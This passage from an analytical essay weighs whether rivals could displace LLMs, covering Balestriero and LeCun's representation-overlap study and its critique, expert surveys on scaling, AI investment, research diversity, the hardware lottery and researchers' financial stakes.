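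The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow. A model turns each picture or text into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Balestriero and LeCun took 1,024 pictures with captions. They found each picture's ten nearest neighbours using a vision model, and each caption's ten nearest neighbours using a text model. They then measured the overlap between the two sets, which would be about 1% by chance.

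They trained text models on descriptions of up to 940 million web images. Their preferred model used LeCun's joint-embedding design and learned to give similar codes to different descriptions of the same image. They call such descriptions "good views". For comparison, they trained one model of the same size on the same texts to predict the next word, as LLMs do, and another to match two damaged copies of a single description.

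| Text model | Weights | Overlap with the vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches different descriptions of an image | 109 million | 18.4% |
| Predicts the next word, same texts | 109 million | 11.1% |
| Matches damaged copies, same texts | 109 million | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM | 72 billion | 15.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, an LLM | 70 billion | 15.1% |

The small model beat an LLM with 660 times as many weights. Its design also reached about the same overlap after 21.6 million samples as the next-word model did after 900 million, 42 times as many. The comparison between the first three rows is the most convincing, because the texts and model size were the same. This measure depends heavily on what a model learns to treat as similar.

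The measure is agreement with a vision model, though, not ability. The small text model cannot hold a conversation or write a program. It did well on one practical test, in which Balestriero and LeCun matched it to a vision model without any paired examples and used the two together to classify pictures. On a set with 100 categories, the top five guesses included the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 48% for an LLM with 8 billion weights. This is a real advantage, but few people use an LLM to classify pictures.

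The lead that Balestriero and LeCun's method had over the large LLMs also depended partly on another LLM. Two of the three texts for each image came from a captioning program that was built on an LLM and had a vision component trained on pictures paired with text. When they replaced these captions with paraphrases made from text alone, the overlap fell from 10.7% to 6.0% in a smaller experiment. They acknowledge this dependence, and also that they tuned the settings only for their preferred method. One repeat of the main experiment with a different setting reached only 12.1%, although the average of all four runs was still higher than the result for any LLM they tested.

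The study also shows the risk of extrapolating a trend. Balestriero and LeCun fitted a formula to runs of up to 80 million samples to predict how often their models would pick the right caption for a picture. For 85 new runs of up to 133 million samples, the formula predicted the results about as accurately as repeating each run would have. At 320 million samples, it predicted 45.5% for the best kind of training, but the model reached 41.8%. By then the model had gone through the same images 31 times, and the formula did not account for repetition.

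The study includes a theorem that, under certain conditions, separately trained models of this type learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, replied within weeks that the theorem does not cover the experiments. One of its conditions is that every description contains enough information to identify the full scene, and a caption does not. Balestriero and LeCun also say that none of their experiments meets the conditions exactly.

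Li's other objection is that the theorem may be empty even in the ideal case. Suppose the world has three equally common scenes, a dog, a bus and a cake, and a model must give each scene one number. Training rewards the model for giving the same number to two views of the same scene, and requires the numbers to have an average of 0 and a fixed spread. One model could use numbers in the proportions 1, −1 and 0, and another 1, 1 and −2. Once scaled to the same spread, both are perfect solutions, yet they are uncorrelated. With a single number, the only possible rotation is a change of sign, which does not turn one solution into the other.

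The theorem avoids this outcome by assuming that the best solution is unique. Li shows that this assumption is false if good views always come from exactly the same scene and the model has too few numbers to tell all the scenes apart. The theorem could still apply if training also linked related scenes. Li accepts that the experiments are evidence about which kinds of training pairs work better, so the criticism affects the proof much more than the measurements.

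LeCun and Balestriero have a stake in the matter. Dina reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at his startup, AMI, and both list it as an affiliation. The analysis does not cover such world models, because they rely on a trained predictor and the models in this study have none.

The closest match in the history of neural networks is probably the digit record that Simard and his colleagues set in 2003. That was also a careful comparison on a small benchmark, and it was a real sign of strength, but it did not force other researchers to change methods. To produce a result like ImageNet, a rival would have to beat LLMs at work their developers are already trying to do, such as fixing software, or succeed at something they have tried and failed to do, such as running a household robot.

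No rival to LLMs has done this yet, so skeptics have no counterpart to the most important event in the episode. This is only weak evidence that LLMs are safe from being displaced, because deep networks had no such result in 2008 either. When the speech result came a year later, most computer vision researchers kept using hand-designed features for another three years.

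## Who is the minority now: consensus, money and research diversity

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were an overlooked minority in 2005, and people in both camps now say they are in the minority too. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was coming, and that others had called them crazy for trusting trend lines. LeCun complains that the AI industry is a monoculture in which nearly everyone works on LLMs. They can both be right, because Aschenbrenner was describing general opinion and LeCun was describing what companies pay people to build.

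### What researchers expect from scaling

Skeptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey drew 475 responses from the AAAI community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) took the result as a sign that most academics in the field agree with LeCun.

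Respondents could have given that answer for two different reasons. Some may doubt that larger models will keep gaining abilities, while others may doubt that those abilities will ever amount to general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates these two questions. Only the first group expects progress to stall. The answer also doesn't show when respondents expect AGI. Even Alexander, who thought in 2022 that AGI would probably need a paradigm shift, might have ticked "unlikely".

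The sample was small and mostly academic. Two-thirds of the respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, the study of robots and other agents with bodies. If the share who chose the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

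Of the survey respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. The proofs of 2026 are evidence against an estimate that high, at least in mathematics, because the symbolic programs mainly checked what LLMs had found.

Later surveys have asked different questions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts about AGI, which it defined as an affordable commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all desk work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. A researcher in AAAI's 76%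 could consistently give these answers by expecting the necessary new methods to arrive in the 2030s or 2040s.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the same panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over fifteen years. AI has since done this with the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, which was proved about a year after the panel's results appeared. Panelists who gave low chances often argued that LLMs could not do such work and that it would take entirely new architectures, perhaps neurosymbolic ones. The Riemann proof relied on Lean, which they could cite in support, but Lean dates from 2013 and is hardly a new architecture.

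Some experts nevertheless still doubted scaling in late 2026. On November 10, ten days before the Riemann proof, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published an assessment by twelve experts. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, they credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years but said that new, high-quality data was running short and that computing for the leading models costs too much. They expect the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

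All three could happen without replacing LLMs, so this forecast is much milder than LeCun's. The assessment is also not fully independent of the AAAI report. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the Stanford panel, had also served on the AAAI panel, and Peter Norvig, another member of the Stanford panel, had contributed to the AAAI report's chapter on AGI.

Whether AI companies should slow down is a separate matter. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Someone who was sure that LLMs were about to stall would have less reason to ask for this.

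### Where the money goes

AI investment in the United States reached $285.88 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The Stanford panel wrote that spending on data centers and chips had surpassed earlier investment booms. Given these sums, academic opinion probably does not decide how much is spent on scaling.

However, a company can invest in scaling without expecting it to produce AGI. Customers may pay for a larger model that writes better code, whether or not it is a step towards human-level intelligence. Demis Hassabis leads the development of Google's Gemini models as head of Google DeepMind, but said at Davos in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. The spending therefore does not show that companies disagree with the AAAI respondents.

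The spending may also be weak evidence of returns. The Stanford panel wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its effects do not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Investors are paying for results they expect later, and they could be wrong.

In 2005, academic researchers reviewed one another's papers and grant applications, so a method that lost favour with them also lost most of its research funding. Today, a few companies can spend more on LLMs in a month than universities could spend on machine learning in years, whatever academics think. Advocates of scaling are a minority among AAAI's respondents, but so are skeptics among people with large budgets. Neither group is in the position of the neural network researchers of 2005, who lacked both money and their colleagues' support.

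### What funding changes for a rival

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research backed a programme led by Hinton from 2004, with LeCun and Bengio among its members. It mainly helped researchers at several universities meet and exchange ideas, and its budget was tiny compared with those of today's AI companies. LeCun's startup AMI, by contrast, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026.

Other companies with unorthodox plans have raised similar amounts. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded to pursue new ways for models to learn, had raised $3 billion by April 2025. World Labs, the company of ImageNet creator Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion in February 2026 for models that represent three-dimensional space. None of the three companies is trying to do without neural networks, so investors are backing possible successors to LLMs but not to deep learning.

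These sums are large for research but small by the industry's standards. AMI's $1.03 billion is about what a leading developer was spending on one model in 2024, according to Amodei. The three companies' combined funding is less than 2% of American AI investment in 2025 alone.

Money can get an idea tested sooner, but it cannot make the idea correct, as with Cyc. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neglected approach has a 10% chance of being good enough to replace LLMs. If it is, a poor research group has a 10% chance of proving so within five years, and a rich company has a 60% chance. Funding then raises the chance that the approach replaces LLMs within five years from 1% to 6%, even though the approach itself is no better.

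Funding also makes failure more informative. If the five years pass without a result, the poor group's approach still has a 9% chance of being good enough, while the company's has only about 4%. In 2005, supporters of neural networks could say that nobody had given large networks a fair test, but LeCun will find it harder to say that about world models if they have achieved little by 2031.

The displacement of LLMs would also be less of a surprise now. Most vision researchers had paid little attention to convolutional networks before AlexNet won. Once a company has raised a billion dollars, its competitors know what it is trying to do, and they can hire people who understand the method or copy it when it starts to work. An existing AI company might then be the one to displace LLMs.

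### Whether research has narrowed

The number of well-funded rivals depends partly on how many different ideas researchers explore. Klinger and colleagues (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed the text of AI papers on arXiv to find out whether the range of topics was growing or shrinking. They used several measures of diversity. A standard one, the Rao-Stirling index, takes account of how different the topics are from each other as well as how evenly papers are spread among them:

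D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of papers on two different topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between those topics, and the sum covers every ordered pair. If half of a field's papers are about one kind of transformer and half about another, at a distance of 0.2, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If 90% of a second field's papers are about transformers and 10% about logic programming, at a distance of 0.9, the index is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.16. The second field counts as more diverse, even though 90% of its papers are on one topic, because its two topics are much further apart.

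Klinger and colleagues found that research diversity rose as deep learning emerged and people applied it in many settings, then stagnated and perhaps began to decline. Companies did less work on health applications and ethics, and more on the hardware and infrastructure needed to scale up deep learning. Other researchers also cited company papers more often, even after adjusting for topic. Smaller academic institutions seemed to help preserve diversity.

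This gives LeCun's complaint some support, but the decline was slight, and the study predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover the period after LLMs became a major business. An approach can also gain researchers while its share of the field falls. If a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 20,000 while an unusual approach falls from 10% of them to 2%, the number of people working on it rises from 100 to 400.

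In 2024 François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, went further and said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing so much attention to LLMs (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). This can't be tested without knowing how research would have gone if OpenAI had acted differently. An OpenAI model closed the gap on Chollet's puzzles the same year.

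Computer scientists have used the field's history to argue for more varied research. The Computing Community Consortium's white paper *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) discusses what might follow the present paradigm, which the consortium describes as already 15 years old. The paper's lead author, David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the consortium that every advance in AI had come from exploring "ideas that didn't fit the dominant paradigm".

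AlexNet was heretical, at least in computer vision, but GPT-3 was largely an existing design made much bigger. Jensen's weaker claim, that researchers should explore "along a broad front", can hold even if some past advances were not heretical, as long as there is a reasonable chance that the next one will be.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher then at Google, gave one explanation of how a field narrows in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea may win because it suits the chips and software of its time, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades because ordinary processors carry out instructions mostly in sequence, while a neural network consists largely of multiplications that can be done at the same time. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats.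 A year later, another team did comparable work on a small cluster of machines with GPUs.

Chip designers have since built processors around the matrix multiplications in deep networks, so a method that needs some other operation now starts at a disadvantage. One of Hooker's examples is the capsule network, which runs poorly on such chips. Hardware probably does not fully explain why capsule networks failed, because some capsules stopped responding during training, and a faster chip would not have fixed that. Still, the hardware disadvantage is a good reason to be careful about assuming that every neglected method was fairly tested.

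Existing hardware puts some rivals to LLMs at a greater disadvantage than others. LeCun's world models can use transformers and run on the same chips as LLMs, but spiking networks are much less suited to those chips. Designing a new chip takes years and costs tens of millions of dollars. Most academic groups could not have afforded that in 2005, but a company with AMI's funding could.

Narrowing would matter less if, as Alexander expects in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the leading companies quickly tried other approaches once scaling stalled. They would have the computing power, at least for a method that runs on existing chips. But they would also need promising proposals "lying around", and somebody has to develop them while LLMs are still improving. Convolutional networks were available in 2012 because a few people had kept working on them through years of rejected papers. If graduate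 students now avoid unusual approaches because the jobs are in LLMs, companies will have fewer worked-out ideas to try. The startups and the smaller universities in the study by Klinger and colleagues offer some protection against this.

### What people stand to gain

In 1995, Jackel and Vapnik made bets on the future of neural networks, each for a fancy dinner. Researchers at the time had reputations and careers at stake, which can be enough to distort judgment. An expert in SVMs would have lost standing if neural networks had returned, and a student who chose neural networks risked not finding a job. But very few people could get rich by persuading others that one method would win.

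Many of the people who use the analogy today have a financial stake in the debate. Amodei runs a company that needs investors to pay for larger models, and Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund after publishing his forecasts. Fortune noted that company leaders' predictions of AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware. On the other side, LeCun, Sutton, Sutskever and Jones have all co-founded companies whose value depends on LLMs not being enough. So has Hooker, who served on the Stanford panel and whose startup, Adaption Labs, is a bet against simply building larger models.

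Academics who sell nothing also have financial interests. The Computing Community Consortium reports that panelists discussing the white paper agreed that universities and government programmes must play a central role in risky, long-term AI research. The advice may be sound, but following it would also bring money to the people who gave it.

None of this shows that anyone is insincere. People tend to found or join companies whose approach they already believe in, so a financial stake can result from an opinion rather than cause it. LeCun, for example, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". He was still chief AI scientist at Meta, which was developing its own LLMs. He has said much the same since founding AMI, so the new company cannot be why he holds the view, though it gives him a reason to state it more often and less cautiously.

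A statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interests. Jones's remark that coding agents are still making major advances did not help him sell an alternative to the transformer, and Amodei had no commercial reason to concede that training data might run short. Hassabis's comment at Davos is harder to interpret. It plays down the models that Google sells, but if AGI needs new discoveries, a company with a large research laboratory is well placed to make them.

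O'Donovan and colleagues cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. That would be a reason to trust the builders of LLMs when they express doubt. The finding fits Amodei less well, since he works as close to the technology as anyone and is very confident. The people who know most about the latest models work for the companies that sell them, and outsiders can seldom tell whether an executive's confidence comes from unpublished results or from the need to raise money.
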